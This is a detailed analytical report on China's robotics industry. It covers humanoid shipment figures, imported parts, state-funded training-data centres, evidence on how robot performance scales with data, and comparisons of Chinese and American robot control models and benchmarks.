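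The claim that China ships 97% of the world's humanoids also refers to the first half of 2026, though a spokesman for the national statistics bureau repeated it in September without giving a period, as HKCNA's *China's Humanoid Robot Shipments Reach 97% of World Total* (2026) reports. IDC's figure is 78%, mainly because it counts more than 5,000 robots for the rest of the world, while Smart Analytics Global counts fewer than 600. Their counts for China are close, at about 19,000 and 18,500.

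IDC may be counting robots by where the customers are instead of by who made them. UDN reports that AgiBot had over 45% of "the Chinese market", and its 8,600 robots are about 45% of IDC's 19,000. Robots that Chinese companies export would then fall into the other 22%. CNMRA estimates that approximately 30% of Chinese humanoids were exported in 2025. If this is right, Chinese companies could make nearly all the world's humanoids and still sell a fifth of them abroad.

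Wei expects production to pass 100,000 in 2026. Counterpoint projects worldwide shipments of just over 50,000, and ITHome's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Top 16,000 in Q3* (2026) puts its total for the first nine months at more than 38,000. Unless shipments rise sharply in the last quarter, the ministry's forecast will depend on a broad definition or on unsold robots.

### The robots already at work

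Statistics on industrial robots are far better than those on humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, uses a standard definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". It has only begun to collect its own figures on humanoids, starting with 2025.

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world's new installations, and had 2,027,000 in use, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). In 2025 it installed 354,000, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The United States, now the second-largest market, installed almost 38,500 that year.

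Chinese output is higher again, but the Chinese figures don't match the federation's. MERICS's figure of 556,000 for 2025 probably belongs to 2024, because the newspaper article it cites appeared in August 2025. Factories worldwide installed only 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, so the Chinese figure almost certainly includes machines that the federation leaves out. Output is clearly growing, and it rose another 29.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Industrial Robot Output Up 29.1% in First Three Quarters* (2026).

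Industrial robots may also gain from AI sooner than humanoids. In *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the IFR expects wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years. It does not expect humanoids to become general factory helpers in the near or medium term, since a machine with fewer joints, all suited to one task, is faster and more reliable.

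### The parts China still buys abroad

MERICS says Germany's Schaeffler and the Japanese companies THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. According to the newsletter The Body Problem, a US congressional commission found in November 2025 that China imported about 90% of its ball screws and 70% of its precision actuators. China could depend on these imports and still sell robots for $25,000, because a small humanoid that dances can use less accurate parts than one that must place a plug within half a millimetre, as in the ministry's battery-pack example.

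Force sensing is also a weakness, though the evidence is less direct. Chinese humanoids struggle to assemble cables and insert small parts, tasks for which people rely on touch. The industry ministry also lists tactile sensing among the core technologies it is trying to advance.

In industrial arms, the Swiss-Swedish company ABB and Japan's Fanuc still lead at the high end, while Chinese makers lead in cheap and mid-range machines. Chinese makers' share of their home market grew from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, and reached 85% in metal and machinery. Their overall share slipped to 55% in 2025. Installations by Chinese suppliers rose 15% that year, but those by foreign suppliers rose 27%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Record purchases by the car industry may partly explain the decline, if car plants prefer high-end arms.

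Chinese suppliers have replaced much of the foreign competition in ordinary industrial robots, and they already had the batteries and magnets. Progress on precise parts is harder to confirm. Morgan Stanley wrote in 2025 that Chinese suppliers were trying new designs, materials and manufacturing processes to close the gap, and the Committee of 100 now says that China can make everything from key chips to complete machines. But the Committee is an industry body and was speaking at a trade show, and being able to make a part doesn't mean being able to make it accurately in volume. In August 2026, output of robot reducers was up 11.4% on a year earlier, according to the statistics bureau, while output of industrial robots was up 34.6%. One month is weak evidence, but if reducer output keeps growing that much more slowly than robot output, Chinese factories will need to import more reducers.

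## Training data: the claim that using robots makes them smarter

Cheap hardware can help China's exports on its own, but it helps China's AI only if building and using many robots leads to better robot software. Robot control models learn from recordings of physical work, so many people in the Chinese industry expect the country with the most machines in use to end up with the most data and the most capable robots. Robert Wu, a technology investor in Shanghai, defends overproduction on these grounds. He told Reuters, in an investigation that SigmaLive published as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, that developers need data and a huge number of machines to collect it.

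The argument describes a loop, and each step depends on conditions that may not hold:

1. Companies and governments deploy robots in workplaces or training centres. Somebody has to pay for machines that are not yet worth their price.
2. The robots record what they see and how they move. The recordings have to cover varied situations, and somebody has to weed out the bad ones.
3. Developers train a control model on the recordings. They need the owners' permission, compatible formats and enough chips.
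4. The new model makes the robots better at their jobs. Extra data has to keep improving performance, including on robots that did not collect it.
5. Better robots win more customers, whose machines record more. Those customers have to let the data leave the building.

Hannas and colleagues also mention the hope that networked robots will share what each one learns and so shorten the path to AGI. The Chinese state is already paying to deploy robots, but it is less certain that using them will make them smarter.

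### Why robots are short of data

Developers of language models could start with the vast amounts of text already on the internet, but nobody had kept a similar record of physical work. A good robot recording pairs each camera image with the positions of the robot's joints and, ideally, the force of its grip. Videos of people doing tasks such as pouring tea don't include these measurements. Six Degrees of Robotics adds that robots need to experience recovery from failure and the effects of wear and friction, which they can't get from the web either.

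*HumanScale* (2026), a study of human video as training material, puts all public robot data at about 20,000 hours, roughly what a single laboratory may hold privately. The analyst Poe Zhao cited industry estimates to Reuters of 500,000 hours of high-quality data, which presumably includes private collections. By the same estimates, robots need 100 million hours to reach true physical intelligence. That target is a guess, since nobody has trained a robot on anything close to that much data.

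Training data must be varied as well as plentiful. A robot that has learned a task at one workstation may fail at the next because the lighting, the angle or the object has changed, so companies often have to collect new data for each use. Zhang Haiwei, the founder of a Hangzhou robot company, says in Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) that training data for a single application could cost tens of millions of yuan.

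### Four sources of data

A teleoperated robot records its own camera images and joint positions, so the data is in the form the model needs. But every hour of data takes a robot, a trained operator, a staged scene and maintenance. Even ALOHA, a low-cost system, costs about $20,000 per station, according to *HumanScale*. Data output grows only as fast as the number of robots and paid operators.

People can film training video without a robot by wearing a camera that records their own hands as they work. HumanNet, the collection behind the *HumanScale* study, holds a million hours of human activity, over 800,000 of them filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. But human hands differ from robot hands, and software usually has to estimate from the images how the human hands moved. Robbyant, the robotics unit of the Chinese technology company Ant Group, gathered about 20,000 hours of this video for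 a model it presented in July 2026 and kept half. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Foundation to Application* that the team removed clips in which nobody handled an object, other people's hands intruded or the estimated movement was physically impossible.

Some tools for collecting training data fall between teleoperation and video. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, collected over 100,000 hours of data with handheld devices that a person uses much like a robot's gripper. *SuperSuit* (2026) compared a wearable rig with teleoperation on a crate-stacking task. Collecting 410 demonstrations took about 31 hours by teleoperation alone and about 13 hours when nearly all of them came from the rig, with a robot needed for less than one of those 13 hours. The robot trained mainly on the rig's data succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, slightly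 fewer than the 15 of 20 for the robot trained on teleoperation data.

Simulation produces data without a physical machine. DexForce, a Chinese company that specialises in it, says it can prepare some industrial tasks for deployment in six to eight hours and reports success above 99.9% in specified precision operations, according to Arab News. But a simulator only approximates contact between real objects. *PRIME W0* (2026), a robot model, was trained on about 10,000 hours of data, with 60% from teleoperation, 30% from handheld devices and only 10% from simulation. The simulated data added examples of long tasks and tasks with a lot of contact, which are expensive to record physically.

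In autonomous practice, robots try tasks by themselves and record the results. This is the data source closest to the loop, since a working robot would produce data as a by-product of its job. However, if the robot mostly fails, most of that data will be of failed attempts. AgiBot's researchers found a use for these in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) by training one part of their model to look at a scene before and after a movement and work out which movement had caused the change. A dropped cup is as useful for this as a successful pour, so the 32,000 hours of training data for this part could include failed attempts and recordings from deployed robots.

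| Source | Cost | Quality | Scale so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Exact record of the robot's own movements | About 6,000 hours in *PRIME W0*; the bulk of many training sets |
| Human video and handheld devices | A person with a camera or a gripper | Natural and varied, but harder to translate into robot movements | A million hours in HumanNet; over 100,000 at Xiaomi |
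| Simulation | Mostly software and compute | Exact records of approximate physics | No physical limit, but only 1,000 hours in *PRIME W0* |
| Autonomous practice | A robot, plus people to supervise it | Real contact, many failures | Part of a 32,000-hour mixture at AgiBot |

### Inside a training ground

Local governments have concentrated on teleoperation. The magazine Rest of World, cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), counted more than 40 state-funded training centres that had appeared within about a year. Xinhua reports that China had over 70 open by the end of June 2026 and over 40 more planned or under construction. Most are in the rich regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, but operators are now opening them in smaller cities too.

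Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a 12,000-square-metre centre in Wuhan that cost 200 million yuan. Graduates there spend long hours in imitation kitchens and bedrooms, operating humanoids that serve steamed buns, wipe tables and fold clothes. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026), which seems to cover the same centre, reports 40 trainers with an average age just over 20. They produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, which the centre then reviews, cleans and annotates.

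At a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, Reuters found more than 100 humanoids and about a dozen trainers. The trainers wear headsets that show the robot's view and hold controllers that make its arms copy their movements. The tasks include sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. According to SigmaLive, a novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. The regional government paid UBTech $18 million to equip the site, which has no clear path to profit.

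The Liuzhou and Wuhan figures can't be counts of the same thing. Each Wuhan trainer would have to produce about 500 pieces of data a day, or about one a minute over an eight-hour shift. At 50 attempts per success, that would take 25,000 attempts. A "piece of data" in Wuhan must be much smaller or easier to produce than a "usable movement" in Liuzhou.

This makes it hard to judge official targets, such as Shanghai's goal of 10 million entries. It is unclear whether Shanghai met the goal, and an announcement that it had would mean little without a definition of an entry. The Wuhan centre would need 500 days to produce 10 million pieces. A centre in Beijing generates over 6 million "data points" a year, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing*, so it would need about 20 months to produce 10 million.

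Hours of data are a better measure. Liu (2026) reports in *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks* that a Beijing base run by the robot developer X-Humanoid has over 120 devices and produces 400 hours of data a day. At first, only half of its recordings were good enough, because bright lights spoiled the pictures or robots knocked into props. Three months later, after managers had trained staff and tightened procedures, 95% passed. This is some evidence that staff at training grounds can learn to collect good data.

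Developers still have to clean and label the data they receive. At Robbyant, software removes jerky recordings and those in which the robot stands still more than 95% of the time. Human annotators replay the recorded joint positions over the video to check that the two match. Then Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, divides each video into steps and assigns each step one of 18 labels, such as "pour", "fold" or "wipe". Robbyant began with about 90,000 hours of robot data and kept 50,000. In this case, a Chinese language model helps produce training data for robots, so work on language models also supports robotics.

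Some of the data is public. Beijing's RoboMIND is one of the best-known open datasets, and other teams use it. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) combined its second version with three other open datasets, for about 5,700 hours of robot data. After 3,920 hours of human video were added and poor material was removed, about 4,200 hours remained in all. Robbyant alone collected more than 15 times as much robot data as those four open datasets together. The X-Humanoid base sends its recordings to its own algorithm team and outside partners, so more training grounds don't necessarily mean more public data.

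### What a hundred robots could record

A centre with 100 robots recording 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, would collect 200,000 robot-hours annually. That is more than the 160,000 hours of material that Robbyant reports using for one model, according to Arab News. Robbyant's own paper puts the total at about 60,000 hours, though both totals include 50,000 hours of robot data. The larger total may include material for other models or material that the team later discarded.

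Real centres record far less than 8 hours a day per robot. The X-Humanoid base gets about 3.3 hours from each device, perhaps because operators have to rest, reset the scene and fix faults. At that rate, the 100 robots would produce about 83,000 hours a year. If a developer kept the same share of its data as Robbyant, it would have about 46,000 hours. One well-run centre could therefore supply most of the robot data for a model like Robbyant's in a year, but it would need an operator for every robot that was recording.

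The same centre would take 1,200 years to collect the 100 million hours in the industry estimate. Seventy centres of that size would take about 17 years, even if developers kept all the data. X-Humanoid's goal is a million hours, which would take nearly seven years at 400 hours a day. If robots really need 100 million hours, teleoperation can't supply them, and the loop has to use data from video, simulation or robots that work without an operator.

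### How much better robots get with more data

AgiBot ran one of the most detailed tests of how the amount of training data affects performance. For *GE-Act 2.0*, it trained versions of a model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, then gave each version ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, including pouring, stacking and closing a drawer. The training data included none of the rooms, lighting or individual objects used in the test, and the robot had no chance to practise. On the robot that supplied most of the data, the success rate rose from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%.

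The test doesn't isolate the effect of data. Larger datasets also got more training time, up to the limit of AgiBot's compute budget, and every version started from components that the team had already trained on more than 30,000 hours. The gains were also uneven. The robot succeeded in 77% of its attempts at wiping, which had 824 hours of data, and in 3% at sweeping, a similar motion with 65 hours. It never managed to pull a zip. Across 19 groups of skills, the correlation between training hours and success was 0.80. This is encouraging for training grounds, because they can choose to practise the skills that lack data.

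Other experiments also find gains, but the gains shrink as the amount of data grows. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), researchers pretrained AgiBot's earlier GO-1 model on different numbers of demonstrations. The average score was 0.28 without pretraining, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The distance from a perfect score followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in data removing about a fifth of the remaining gap. If the curve continued, a score of 0.9 would take about a million times more data. Better models or better data could change the curve, but these results give little support for relying on quantity alone.

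*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), from Robbyant, reports that performance did not level off as robot data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. This fits a power law, in which performance keeps improving but each equal gain requires more data than the last.

Tasks that require more precision also need more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) varied the precision required in three robot tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks. It found that the logarithm of N, the number of demonstrations needed, rises linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the error the task allows and c is a limit that depends on the system. As P approaches c, the data needed grows without bound, and below c no amount of data is enough. For a job like the industry ministry's battery-plug example, better parts may therefore help more than extra practice.

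Robots may need fewer demonstrations when the demonstrations are more varied. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) describes a robot trained to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks. In the rubbish task, halving the number of demonstrations noticeably hurt performance when they covered only 4 kinds of object, but made almost no difference when they covered 16. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a review of such studies, likewise concludes that diversity is often more useful than repeating the same condition.

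The results on human video are more of a challenge to the Chinese bet on robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) pretrained models on equal hours of human video or robot data and tested them on simulated tasks. Robot data did slightly better at 100 hours in two of three settings, but human video did better in all three from 500 hours up. At 5,000 hours, the model trained on human video succeeded in 52.3% of attempts in unfamiliar scenes, against 45.6% for the model trained on robot data. *EgoScale* (2026) found that the performance of real robot hands kept improving with more human video, with no sign of diminishing returns in the range tested.

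How developers label the video matters a great deal. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) held the robot data fixed and added up to 5,000 hours of human video. When the model learned its own compact code for movements, success on three real tasks rose from 55% to 85%. With estimated hand positions instead, success rose to 75% at 3,000 hours and then fell back to 55%. Each figure comes from only 60 attempts, so some of the variation may be chance.

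### Sharing data between bodies

Chinese makers' humanoids differ in sensors, joints and control systems, so data from one machine often doesn't work on another. Liu's report from the X-Humanoid base describes this as a growing problem. If skills can't transfer between robots, the data from China's roughly 150 makers will remain in small, separate datasets.

The AgiBot experiment offers some evidence that data from one robot can help another. A second robot supplied less than 2% of the training data, yet its success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.1% as the full dataset grew. It succeeded at flipping objects 20% of the time with only 1.2 hours of its own data on that skill. Both robots are AgiBot designs, so transferring skills between competitors' robots may be harder.

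Robbyant tried a wider range of robots. Wu and colleagues describe 20 types, from single arms to humanoids with five-fingered hands, and a shared format of 55 numbers for the position of every arm, hand, waist and wheel. A robot without a waist leaves those fields empty. The resulting model could control two different mobile robots through long tasks. Common formats look feasible within one company. An industry standard for dataset quality, due to take effect on 1 November 2026, may help make them feasible between companies.

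Better language models can make up for some of the missing robot data. *ScaleVLA* (2026) built robot control on vision-language models of different sizes. A model with 552 billion parameters inserted a charger more reliably than one with 2 billion, and its advantage was largest where robot data was scarce. The country that leads in software could therefore need less robot data to get the same result.

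### Whether factories give China an edge

Six Degrees of Robotics makes the strongest version of the Chinese case. The newsletter treats China's 2 million industrial robots as an accidental data advantage that the Five-Year Plan's training grounds will turn into a lasting one. But most of those robots repeat one set movement, which makes them a poor source of training data.

An arm that makes the same weld 2,000 times a day produces the same training example each time, and the research on variety suggests that the repeats add little. Many such arms also follow a program without using cameras, so their logs would lack the images that a control model needs.

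Factory owners also have little reason to give recordings to a robot maker that supplies their competitors, because the recordings could reveal how they make their products. The June 2026 campaign opens some factories to robot makers, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone else will see the data. MERICS also finds that datasets are hard to share because software and hardware lack common standards.

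Supporters of the strategy can reply that it never depended on the arms, and that China's advantage could lie in its workplaces, where millions of people still do jobs that robots can't. Spirit AI, a Chinese start-up, has hired around 1,000 people to record everyday and industrial activities, and ACE Robotics uses wearable sensors to capture workers' movements and grip in shops and hotels. X Square Robot has collected data in 100 homes. Human video does well in the experiments, so collecting this kind of data may be a better use of China's industrial base than collecting logs from welding arms. Cheap local robots also make it easier to test the results.

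This reply undercuts part of the original argument, though. If the best data comes from people with cameras, a country doesn't need the most robots to collect it. American companies can also hire people to record it, and anyone can use web video. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Robbyant model that learns much of its control from web video and adapts to a new task with 10 to 15 demonstrations. China's factories would still matter for collecting those demonstrations and for finding out what goes wrong on a real production line.

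The deployment loop remains largely untested. *Teach and Grow* observes that existing studies mostly measure the effect of training on more data in advance, and do not measure whether a working robot turns its own experience into lasting skills. The fleet that could provide such evidence is also small. Zhu Kai, who manages a Chinese training centre, says in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* that fewer than 5% of the 23,000 humanoids China shipped in the first half of 2026, or fewer than 1,150, can do practical tasks on a production line.

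## Robot control models: where Chinese and American developers stand

If fewer than 5% of new Chinese humanoids can do useful work on a production line, their control software, or "brain", is much of the reason. Gao Yang, a co-founder of Spirit AI, told Reuters that the brain is "the weakest link in the complete robotics stack", as Arab News reports. He was comparing the brain with the other parts of a robot, and American robots have the same weakness. It is harder to tell whether Chinese brains are worse than American ones, because Chinese models lead some public rankings but the strongest American models don't appear in them.

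### How a vision-language-action model works

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf. A robot with a vision-language-action model (VLA) repeats the following cycle until the cup is there:

1. The software collects the latest camera images, the text of the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. It cuts the images into small patches and the text into short pieces, and converts each one into a list of numbers.
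3. The backbone, a language model that can also process images, updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every list draw on the others that are most relevant to it, so the list for the word "cup" picks up information from the patches that show a cup.
4. The action module turns the result into a short sequence of motor commands, often covering about a second of movement.
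5. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, and the cycle starts again with new images.

Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains that a VLA has many of the same components as a language model. The main difference is the action module. In π0, an early model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, this module uses a technique called flow matching. During training, the software takes a recorded movement A and a set of random numbers ε of the same size, and mixes them:

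x = tA + (1 − t)ε

x is pure noise when t is 0 and the real movement when t is 1. The module receives x, t and the backbone's output, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, it starts with fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction.

This lets the robot choose one of several good movements. If half the people who recorded the training data reached around a bottle from the left and half from the right, a module that averaged their movements would drive the hand into the bottle.

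Robots have to react quickly, which limits the size of the backbone, but smaller backbones cope less well with unfamiliar situations and long tasks. Google researchers built the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023 by training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the largest version had 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and produces a second of movement in 73 milliseconds. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, probably has trillions.

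### Planning and prediction

Many developers therefore add a second, slower model that plans. Google tried this in 2022 with a system called SayCan. A language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", and other software carried out each step.

Google DeepMind still divides the work this way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that observes the room, works out the steps, passes them to a VLA and tracks progress. It can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and can retry failed steps. Other companies use a general model as the planner. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models and that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future coordinator of Tesla's Optimus. Nvidia's open GR00T N1 model (2025) has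 both parts in one system. The vision-language part runs about 10 times a second, and the movement part sends commands 120 times a second.

A VLA turns camera images directly into robot actions. A world model predicts how a possible movement would change the current scene, often by generating video. A robot can use it to compare several movements before choosing one. It can also generate a short video of the task going well, then work out which movements would produce that result. AgiBot used before-and-after images to train a component that works out the movements. Developers can also turn the predictions into artificial training data.

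The drawback is that errors build up, because each prediction depends on the one before. A cup slightly out of place in the first frame may be floating in mid-air by the fiftieth. Generating video also takes a lot of compute. MERICS calls the concept broad and ill-defined but finds that many practitioners see it as the way forward. Interest in China is high. Unitree has about 30 researchers working on AI that predicts how objects behave, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expects the industry to move from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world, as Qian reports.

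### What the rankings compare

The best public result for a Chinese robot control model comes from RoboArena, which Nvidia helped create with Stanford, Berkeley and others. Evaluators give two models the same task on a real robot arm and judge which did better, and RoboArena turns many such judgments into scores. The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026) reports that Spirit AI's Spirit v1.6 took first place in June 2026 with 1,924 points. Two Nvidia models followed, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881 and DreamZero with 1,763.

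If the scores work like chess ratings, a 43-point lead means evaluators would prefer Spirit AI's model to Cosmos3 in about 56% of comparisons. They would prefer it to DreamZero, which was four months old, in about 72%. Spirit AI was therefore roughly level with Nvidia's newest model, released only two days earlier.

Chinese teams have also done well on WorldArena, a test of world models from Tsinghua, Princeton and other universities. Manifold AI's WorldScape-0.2 beat Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5, according to MGR Online's *แซงหน้า Nvidia! สตาร์ตอัปจีนคว้าอันดับ 1 หุ่นยนต์ระดับโลก ท่ามกลางศึกเทคโนโลยีเดือด*, though Cosmos-Predict 2.5 is older than Nvidia's Cosmos3. A Beijing humanoid centre led the track on synthetic training data, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Humanoid 'Embodied Brain' Tops Industry Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026).

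These rankings include few of the best American models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* finds that almost all the American entries on such leaderboards come from organisations that publish their models, like Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI. Physical Intelligence appears only because it published π0.5 in 2025, and has since built better models. Generalist, Skild and Dyna have shown theirs in videos and blog posts, and only Google's partners can use Gemini Robotics 2.5. A Chinese model that ranks first is therefore ahead mainly of the American models that have been published.

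That leaves the results that companies report from their own trials, which measure very different things:

| Model | Result | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Google DeepMind) | 96% success | Humanoids picking metal brackets out of bins and placing them in trays in the right order, at two Mercedes-Benz plants |
| GEN-1.5 (Generalist) | about 60% success | Simple tasks, each after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds |
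| GE-Act 2.0 (AgiBot) | 44.1% success | 100 tasks with unfamiliar rooms and objects and no chance to practise |
| Spirit AI's robots at the battery maker CATL | over 99% of insertions | Connecting flexible wires during battery-pack tests at one plant |

Spirit AI's 99% comes from CATL's robots, which do one job in one place, so it doesn't show that its model is better than Google's. Google's 96% doesn't show that its model is better than Generalist's either. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robots at Mercedes had a few weeks of extra training, while GEN-1.5 had only seconds of demonstration. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* quotes Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, as saying that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks. Her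 colleague Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, and the industry ministry's battery-plug example requires 99%.

Google's earlier results show how much the type of hand matters. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the July version succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions with two-fingered grippers. With five-fingered hands, it screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts and used a dustpan successfully in 32%. Version 2.5 had success rates 30 to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the task. Even a 100% gain on the dustpan task would leave the robot failing about one time in three.

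Physical Intelligence has done well on a set of household challenges using simple grippers and cameras, without force sensors. It trained its model on hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations of each task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the challenges' creator says he wildly underestimated what such hardware could do. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to need a sense of touch.

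GEN-1.5 avoids most of that work because it can follow a new demonstration without retraining, much as a chatbot picks up a pattern from an example in its prompt. Radical Ventures, a venture-capital firm, writes that the demonstration can be a few seconds of robot data, a recording from a simulation, or a person doing the task by hand in front of the cameras. In one test, the robot had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, and it removed the paper first without being told to.

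The Chinese start-up X Square has published research in which robots learn handling skills from a single human video, without retraining for each task. This is the closest Chinese match to GEN-1.5, but X Square and GEN-1.5's developer haven't run the same test.

Other Chinese developers have taken different approaches. Galbot has separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work. MERICS sees this as a sign that a general robot brain is hard to build. Ant Group instead published LingBot-VLA as a "universal brain" for many kinds of robot.

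AgiBot has a successor to GO-1, called GO-2, and its own benchmark. The company says the benchmark covers five abilities: following instructions, spatial reasoning, basic skills, coping with disturbances, and moving from training to real use. The benchmark also supports the π and GR00T models, so it could provide some of the missing comparisons, although AgiBot chose the tasks and knows them best.

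### General language models at the controls

General language models can also control robots without special robot training. Developers give the model camera images and the available commands, and it writes a program or specifies where the gripper should move.

Until recently, language models did poorly at controlling robots. In 2025, Andon Labs had them run a robot vacuum cleaner on office errands such as finding and delivering butter. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%. In July 2026, Anthropic found that general models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that others had already trained. On LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for robot arms, Anthropic's best general model succeeded 5.5% of the time,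 compared with 86% for a specialised VLA.

GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months later. In a test by the independent evaluator Robocurve, Astra succeeded in putting a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks from universities in Hong Kong, the United States and China. It did very well on tasks that require general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but worse than the specialised models on tasks that require precision. Understanding Robots points out that another model could have come first if the set had included a couple more precision tasks. RoboDojo now ranks systems like Astra separately.

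The most detailed test of general models on a humanoid so far is Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, from 25 November 2026. The benchmarking firm had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write code to move a simulated Unitree G1, while a separate controller kept the robot from falling over. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice.

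GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Its average score with partial credit was 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks, which involved a toy piano, an abacus, a conveyor and navigating a warehouse, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. All nine models got full marks on the warehouse task.

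Most of the failures involved grasping. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models placed five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

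Even so, the scores are rising fast. OpenAI gained 25 points in under three months, reaching 46.1 with GPT-6 Astra in early September. Claude Fable's score nearly doubled, from 29.1 for version 5.1 to 57.5 for version 5.2. Google's score barely changed, from 45.5 for Gemini 4 Argon to 46.2 for the later Gemini 4 Neon. The companies may have trained the newer models on robot tasks, but most of the improvement probably came from better coding and spatial reasoning. If so, a lead in general software carries over to robots, as the *ScaleVLA* experiments also suggested.

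Simulations leave out many causes of robot failure, such as overheating and wear, and their designers have to guess the friction and weight of every object. Understanding Robots describes a robot that could walk on almost every floor but failed on one high-friction carpet, and another that shut down while crouching because a chip had shifted over time.

General models also take so long to work out each command that the simulated G1 spent only a small part of each session moving. In Robocurve's tests on real arms, Astra took a median of 16.6 minutes to stand three bottles upright and succeeded in five of ten attempts. When Robocurve let the same model adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded every time and the median fell to four minutes. The AI processing still cost $12.72 per attempt. *Robot-Use Agents*, an MIT article, describes delay and unreliability as real limits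 today but predicts that they can be overcome.

Another new test suggests that AI models are still far from handling longer jobs. Robots' Last Exam, first published on 28 November 2026, has 16 complete workflows set in places such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. When the nine models tested could steer free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. When they controlled a simulated Astribot S1, a Chinese robot with two arms, none completed any, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Fable completed 46 of 80 short separate tasks. The models found the right plan more often than they found a way to carry it out with a real robot's reach and joints.

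General-purpose AI can therefore help robots sooner by planning and doing engineering work than by controlling their movements directly. Google used Gemini 4 Argon to build thousands of simulated trials from camera recordings of a real scene and to find out why tasks failed. As a result, its robots learned over 200 new tasks in weeks instead of months, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a general agent works out how to do new tasks in simulation and its successful attempts become training data for other robot models.

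Chinese robot makers can probably also use American general models for some of this work, as long as they have access to them. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says the company has tested GPT-6 on its robots with encouraging results, and he thinks GPT-7 could bring a breakthrough. It is less clear how good the Chinese alternatives are, because Artificial Analysis didn't include any Chinese models in its test.

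### Nvidia's place in Chinese robots

Chinese developers depend on Nvidia for the data-centre chips that train their models, the Isaac software that simulates practice, and the Jetson computers inside their robots. MERICS finds that most major Chinese robot companies use Nvidia products in some way. Five of them, including Unitree and AgiBot, received early deliveries of Nvidia's newest robot computer, Jetson Thor.

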